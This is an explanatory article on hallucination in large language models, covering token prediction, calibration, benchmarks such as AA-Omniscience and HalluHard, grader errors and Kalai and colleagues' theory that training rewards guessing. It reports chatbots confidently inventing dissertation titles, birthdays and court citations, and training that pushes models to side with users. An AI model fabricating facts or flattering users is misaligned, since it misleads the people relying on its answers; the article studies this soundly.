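# Hallucination in large language models and whether a different architecture can reduce it

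## What hallucination means and how a language model writes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They sometimes produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT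 in 2007. All three titles would suit a computer scientist with Kalai's interests, but they are false, and so are the years. The real dissertation dates from 2001.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes gibberish, which nobody would believe, and a short story that a user asked for. It also excludes true statements, even those the model reached by luck. OpenAI's 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Lucky guesses come from the same process as wrong ones, so counting false statements somewhat understates how often a model guesses.

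Other definitions are broader. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, counts any false information that a language model outputs. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), adds logical contradictions and content with no reliable grounding, which could include the lucky birthday. Two studies that use different definitions can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

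Fabrication is hallucination that invents something, such as a source, a quotation or an event. In an example from Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked what "PGGB" stands for. It gave the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which exists but is the wrong answer, and the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. Only the bureau is a fabrication. The three dissertation titles are also fabrications.

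Hallucination differs from lying in the ordinary sense, which is saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone. A model can produce a false title with no aim to deceive, and without the true title being anywhere in its network. Some models do carry internal signals that an answer is unreliable, which complicates the distinction. Hallucination also differs from honest uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. Each date was more specific than the model had grounds for. The birthday is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would have been true and useful, and "I don't know" would have been acceptable.

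Researchers call a false statement an extrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the world, as the dissertation titles do, and an intrinsic one if it contradicts text the user has supplied. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the intrinsic kind by asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, which anyone can check by looking at the question. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Meta's chatbot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. A summary that changes a figure from the original document is also an intrinsic hallucination. Giving a model the right document can fill a gap in its knowledge, but it does much less to prevent errors about text the model already has.

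The best-documented harm from fabrication is in the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, includes the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 in mid-May 2026, according to Charlotin's own page. By 23 November it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.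 Most involve people representing themselves, Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The flow of new cases seems to be slowing. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think the total is high, all things considered. However, the counts for recent quarters may still grow. Robert's figures leave 944 cases from before 2026, well above the 712 in the database that December, so older cases evidently keep turning up. The database also cannot include fakes that nobody noticed.

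### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. It may receive the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. The network gets a code for each token rather than each letter, which helps explain why counting letters is hard. In Kalai and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

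The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a sentence about the Bank of Canada, which "is expected to" do something to interest rates. Suppose the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The program then draws one of them at random in those proportions, which is called sampling, so it would write "hold" about one time in ten. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Developers can instead make the program always take the most likely token, which makes the output more repeatable, but that token can still be wrong.

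The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given". If "raise" has a probability of 0.6, and the next word has a probability of 0.9 given "raise", the pair has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

These are all probabilities of text. The 0.6 for "raise" is the estimated probability that the sentence continues with that word, and the bank's real intentions affect it only through what people have written about them. Similarly, even if the training text contained nothing about a person's date of birth, the network must still assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. After a request for a day and a month, most plausible continuations are a day and a month, so the model writes a well-formed date unless training has made "I don't know" probable enough.

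Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Most current language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. When a transformer processes a token, it can draw on all the tokens before it.

The first stage is pretraining. The developers run the network over a large corpus and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. With the numbers above, the penalty is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms) if the corpus has "raise" and about 2.3 if it has "hold". An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. OpenAI stresses that this procedure does not label statements true or false, and that the network is given only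 examples of fluent writing. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* warns that the network also learns errors from the corpus, which ends at a fixed date.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They commonly collect people's ratings of its answers and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to favor answers that earn a higher reward. One aim of this stage is to reduce hallucinations, for instance by rewarding the model for expressing doubt, but rewards can also make them more likely. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and according to the life-science paper, this kind of training causes models' tendency to side with the user.

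### Calibration and abstention

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Similarly, a language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Pesaranghader and Li describe the usual way to measure calibration, which is to sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A bin with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. The confidence may come from the token probabilities or from a number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, and these can differ.

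A system can be well calibrated and know very little. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration is still valuable because it lets a system or its user decide when an answer is reliable enough to use.

Declining to answer is called abstention. A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question can leave it blank or guess. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing can only help. If wrong answers lose points, the student has to judge how likely the guess is to be right, and a badly calibrated student will judge poorly. The same applies to a model. A rule such as "abstain below 80% confidence" works only if answers above 80% are right at least that often. It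 fails on what Pesaranghader and Li call high-confidence hallucinations, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high probability.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but nobody would use it. A low error rate can simply mean that a model rarely answers, so for questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions.

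### What "changing the architecture" can mean

People who call for a different architecture often mean quite different changes, the narrowest of which is a change to the network itself. The trigram model, a much simpler design that was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, shows that such a change can matter. It predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues give it two sentences to finish, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". In both cases, the model's prediction depends only on "out of". If it writes "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second, which averages to one half whatever q is. More training data cannot lower that average. A transformer's prediction can also depend on "She" or "He",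 which removes the problem.

Another change alters how the network generates output, with little or no change to the network itself. A system might draft a whole passage and revise it before showing anything to the user, instead of committing to one token at a time.

A system could also store facts outside the model's weights, in a database or a collection of documents. In an ordinary model, facts are spread through the weights, and there is no entry for Kalai's dissertation that anyone could look up or correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, acknowledges that external storage can help. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though academic publications usually get many mentions online from which a model could learn their titles. The paper suggests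 that the network may be a poor way to store titles and that a database would be more reliable.

Finally, developers can add components around an unchanged model, such as a search engine or a checker. The *Nature* paper tests a very simple one, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do not, the system abstains. This method reduced errors in all four models tested, but it also lost some correct answers.

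A new training objective changes what the weights are adjusted to achieve and can leave all of the above as it was. A developer can take an existing transformer, keep its token-by-token output, and reward it for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. A new network that still learns by imitating a corpus has the old objective. Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting a model to the distribution of text produces errors, and they say their analysis does not rely on the transformer or next-word prediction. If they are right, replacing either one leaves that source of error in place, although they allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. Some proposals change both the objective and the architecture. Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would train a predictor to estimate whether statements are true and build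 a larger system around it.

People mainly disagree about which of these changes to make. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading reward guessing, and that the people who run the leading tests should change how they score them. Some expect hallucination to decline as developers build larger models and train them better, without changing the basic design. Critics of word-by-word generation blame the method itself and want to replace it. Others would keep facts outside the network, in records that a model consults and that people can inspect and correct. LawZero argues that developers should design a predictor for honesty and safety from the start, rather than train a system to imitate people and correct it afterwards.

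## How fabrication is measured

Some tests of hallucination ask a model short factual questions without letting it look anything up. Others check each claim in a long answer, or compare a summary with the document it came from. These tests count different things as errors, so they often produce different rankings.

### Short factual questions

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from what they learned in training, without documents or web search. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

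An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, and people reviewed them. Each question needed a single short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert in the field was likely to know. The agent reworded or dropped questions that did not meet these requirements. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a case the Privy Council decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many leading labs to make sure they were hard enough. A model that gets 40% of these questions wrong should therefore do much better on everyday ones.

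Another model then compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The response "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is too imprecise, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that gives no answer and admits not knowing counts as not attempted. A hedged guess such as "perhaps 28.0" presumably counts as incorrect, since the grader uses "not attempted" only for responses with no answer.

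Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The test produces three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which the first version called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It is zero for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so a guess raises the score on average only if it has a better than even chance of being right. On a test scored by accuracy alone, any guess can raise the score, and Kalai and colleagues see this as a cause of hallucination. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a net score of 0 by declining every question. That score would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious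 of those models attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and covers the same number of topics as before. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so a drop does not mean that a model got worse. The firm also published a new sample of questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so outsiders can estimate a model's score well from the public ones.

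### Why the net score and the hallucination rate disagree

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page. At its maximum effort setting, which lets it reason longest before answering, it had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is about 57% (12/21). Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The model abstained or was partially correct on the remaining 9% of questions.

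Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, giving wrong answers to about 4% of the questions it did not get right. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belonged to settings of Fable 5.2. Carbon's accuracy was at most about 66%, because a higher accuracy at that hallucination rate would have put it among them. Its share of wrong answers across all questions was therefore between about 1% and 4%, the upper limit being the share if it had got nothing right. Out of every 100 questions, Fable got at least 13 more right than Carbon, but also about 8 to 11 more wrong.

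Whether Carbon or Fable is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Carbon got 50 of 100 questions right and 2 wrong. Fable would then give 29 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. It would be better if a wrong answer did less than 2.9 times as much harm as a right one did good. That might be true in a pub quiz, but probably not when checking drug doses.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no more false statements. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstain on 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If further training lets it correctly answer 30 of the questions it had abstained on, the rate rises to 10 of 20, or 50%, while its net score (right minus wrong) rises from 40 to 70. This is partly why a rate of 57% sounds worse than it is for a model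 with as much knowledge as Fable. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which by its name has only about 1.7 billion weights, had the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

When the test launched in November 2025, a different model led on each of the three figures. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.1 Opus the highest net score and Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The shares of wrong answers below, and the net scores marked "about", are calculated from the published figures.

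| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. For someone who acts on a model's answers, the share of wrong answers is usually the more useful figure. The hallucination rate matters more to someone building a system that searches the web whenever the model abstains, since that works only if the model abstains when it does not know the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest models like Haiku for such systems.

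### Long answers and their sources

People often ask language models for explanations, reports and advice, which are harder to grade than short answers. The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into single-fact claims and look for evidence on each. In a widely used checker called SAFE, a language model writes a search query for a claim, reads the short extracts that Google returns, and repeats this until it has run five searches. The model then decides whether the results support the claim. Researchers developed SAFE for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, mostly on well-documented topics. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, can have hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact without using the web.

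Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite that result in *HALLUHARD* as a reason to build a harder test. They also point out that a search extract may leave out the relevant passage, which could be in a table or footnote. SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is missing, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model must say whether a witness can testify that the mechanic talked the night before about going to see his mother 1,000 miles away. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

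An automatic judge grades the answers by extracting claims together with their citations. It searches for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, so a checker that only looked up the reference would have passed the claim, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

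For each of the three subjects with citations, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions and took up to five claims from each of the three responses, giving at most 1,500 claims per model. Taking a fixed number of claims keeps a model from gaining an advantage by writing less. It does not fully control for how specific the claims are, so a model that sticks to safe generalities could still do well. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge looks at the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if the code installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or calls a function with arguments it does not take.

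The table gives the results, as percentages, for the two models that Fan and colleagues ran both with and without web search. GPT-5.2 was in its "thinking" mode.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
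| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, although in two cases the rate rose slightly. On the research questions, search reduced citation errors much more than it reduced errors in what the models said about the sources. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the cited source supported, partly because the models often could not open PDFs, the format of many papers. The difference between the two models may also come from their choice of sources, since Opus cited encyclopedias more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often.

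These rates count a true claim as a hallucination if its citation does not support it, so the share of false statements is probably lower. The averages also combine rates per claim in three of the subjects with rates per whole response in programming. Both models were among the strongest in early 2026, and several generations of models have appeared since.

The models' fabrication rates changed over the follow-up questions, which a test with only one question per conversation would have missed. The rates rose in tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first response appeared again later, which suggests that the model was building on its own mistakes. In programming the rates fell, perhaps because conversations that began with "build X" narrowed to fixing a single function.

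In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure papers appear in the training data just enough for models to guess rather than abstain. If so, a test that uses only invented names will make models look more reliable than they are.

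### Fidelity to a supplied document

Intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict text that the user has supplied, need a different test. The grader only has to know whether the text supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, runs a leaderboard for which models write short factual summaries of articles. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that are factually inconsistent with the original article. Vectara excludes articles that a model failed to summarize, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also reports an answer rate, the percentage of articles that the model summarized.

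CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists results from May for eleven models. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate, at 5.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, at 12.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 9.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 Mini beat its larger relative. Recalling facts takes a lot of stored knowledge, but summarizing faithfully mainly requires leaving out anything the article does not contain.

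Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* uses 204 questions about metrics that are missing from very long documents to test whether models will invent evidence for them. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided this 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it worked as an agent, so its result is not directly comparable with the others.

Harvey LAB-AA tests models on 120 legal tasks that require them to produce documents from a set of source files. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task if the document contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

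### Asking the same question in other words

All of these tests count errors without asking what kind they are. A model may give a wrong date because it never learned the right one, or because the wording of the question led it astray. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell these apart in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, a paper from October 2026. They call it a re-elicitation test. When a model gets a question wrong, the researchers ask it again in other words, with other instructions and with other sampling settings, without giving any hints. The results determine one of three labels:

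- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question gets the correct answer, so the knowledge seems to be in the model.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version gets the correct answer, but the model admits doubt in at least one of them.
- **Confabulation:** the model is wrong every time and never admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. A confabulation is not always a fabrication, because the wrong answer may be a real person or company.

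Researchers often endorse the distinction between hallucination and admitted doubt but rarely apply it. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as different from estimating a model's uncertainty. They also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. About 15% of the audited papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had never checked whether rewording the question would have been enough.

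To test whether the labels matter, the team re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They used questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the team asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they also invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed.

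The clearest result is that the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected few confabulations. When the model was not invited to admit doubt, they corrected on average about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, which is still low given that confabulations are supposed to come from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often fail to supply the specific fact the model lacks.

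The results on detection are less certain. With the invitation in place, the same seven methods missed 50% of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions, but the methods differed so much that this gap may not appear with a different selection. On average, the methods gave their highest hallucination scores to responses in which the model had expressed uncertainty, so a detector can appear effective by flagging cases where the model has already warned the user. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the network's internal state were best at detecting confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt.

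The labels can be wrong because a single correct answer is enough to make an error a semantic illusion, and a model can be right by luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of being right at least once in 10 attempts, and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues found that the labels become fairly stable after about 10 rewordings. But for the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama only 13%, which is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. They describe the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how often knowledge is inaccessible, since more rewordings can only turn confabulations into semantic illusions. But lucky guesses can also do this when the knowledge is inaccessible, so the true number may be higher than the limit.

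The label for expressed uncertainty is also generous. A falsehood that a model states with full confidence in its original answer still counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt when the researchers ask again. The drop in confabulations from 36% to 4% therefore shows mainly that the right instruction can bring out doubt about most of these errors. It does not show that users who ask in the ordinary way will see fewer false statements.

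### Errors made by automatic graders

Nearly all of these tests use a language model as the grader, because checking claims by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check just over 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours. The students agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content judgments. HalluHard's judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content judgments. SAFE matched it on 81.8% of content judgments. All ten responses were about research papers, so HalluHard's judge may be more or less accurate on law and medicine.

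Judges can do well when the facts are few and clear. The computer scientist Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography and found that the best judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. This score combines the share of flagged statements that were hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the judge caught, and its maximum is 1.

Grading errors distort low hallucination rates most. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of true statements and 5% of false ones. If 30% of a model's statements are false, the measured rate will be 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%, which is close to the true rate. If only 1% are false, the measured rate will be about 6%, and most of the statements marked false will be true. As models improve, a leaderboard can end up ranking them mainly by how often the grader misjudges their statements.

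The answer key can be wrong too. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions have errors, and GPT-5 with web search scores 95.1% on it, so errors in the key may account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%.

Changing the grader can change the scores even when the models stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience, and changed the graders for some other tests at the same time. Most models' scores on the firm's overall index changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

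A grader may also favor models from its own family. For some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges from three companies to reduce this bias, but AA-Omniscience has a single grader. HalluHard used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini both to judge the answers and to write many of the questions, and several of the models it tested were OpenAI's. This bias is probably smaller when the grader only compares a short answer with a key, as on AA-Omniscience, than when it decides whether a long document supports a claim.

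## The view that training and grading reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two incentives. Pretraining rewards a model for imitating the distribution of text, and they prove that a good imitation will include false statements even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Post-training could remove many of these falsehoods, but developers compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. They propose changing how the leading tests are scored, which does not require a new architecture.

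### Judging statements and writing them

A model trained on true sentences can still write false ones, for reasons that are not obvious. A model could avoid errors by answering everything with "I don't know" or by reciting random passages from an error-free corpus, but pretraining penalizes such models because they model language poorly. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid to show that a good model of language will err.

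In this task, called Is-It-Valid, a classifier has to label a statement as valid or not. The plausible statements on a subject form a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. Each statement the classifier sees has a 50% chance of coming from the training distribution, which is assumed to contain only valid statements, and a 50% chance of being an error picked at random from E.

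A base model can serve as the classifier because it already gives every statement a probability. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The classifier's mistakes then set a floor under the model's error rate, which is the probability that it writes an error:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The examiner shows each error with a probability of 1/(2|E|), so the model writes an accepted error more than twice as often as the examiner shows it.

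The classifier can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose such statements make up 40% of the training distribution. They are 20% of what the examiner shows, so they add 20 points to the misclassification rate. A model that matches the training distribution also puts about 40% of its own probability on statements below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, nearly 40 points, goes to errors, which is almost twice the 20 points of misclassification.

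The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. It is 1/364 for a birthday, but 1 for a true-or-false question, which makes the floor useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

The term δ measures the mismatch between the model and its training text, as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. A model that always writes "I don't know" has a large δ because that phrase makes up all of its output but little of the training text, so the floor does not constrain it.

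The floor can be very close to the model's actual error rate, as it is for the birthday of someone who never appears in the corpus. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The floor is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

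Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose 70% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 60% of the training text does, so that δ is 0.1. The model would predict the text better if it slightly lowered all its probabilities above the threshold and raised the others. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the average penalty starts to change under this adjustment. If δ is not zero, training can therefore lower the penalty further, provided the network is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold.

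### Facts that appear only once

The floor is high only where a classifier is bound to make many mistakes. A model can learn to recognize a correctly spelled word it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no useful pattern. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and assume that each question has one right answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Under that assumption, learning some people's birthdays does not help a model predict anyone else's.

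How often a model errs on arbitrary facts depends on how many it has never seen. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, which is called the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species the naturalist has not yet caught. Species caught only once could easily have been missed, so their number gives a rough idea of how many similar species were missed.

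The singleton rate applies this estimate to facts. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples, so it is a share of mentions rather than of facts. If a corpus gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, although two of the three birthdays are singletons.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

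error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from known guarantees for Turing's estimate. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The third is about 145.5/10,000, or 1.5 points, since the natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore about 18%, before subtracting δ. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method can achieve an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this case, so the minimum for calibrated models lies between these two figures. With a million examples, the third term would be almost 12 points and the lower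 bound would drop below 8%.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone it had not seen. But people who write about a birthday usually give the date, and a model that fits their text will give one about as often. The theorem's lower bound on errors holds even if some answers in the corpus are "I don't know".

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a simpler version, first posted in 2023. In it, a model only writes statements, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain. One of their example statements is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is helpful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a system that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly make them up. If half of the posts about lunches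 appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the ones it writes.

Most publication titles appear online many times, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They also say that different architectures and learning algorithms may reduce this kind of hallucination. Invented references, the best-known fabrications, are therefore largely outside the scope of the theorem.

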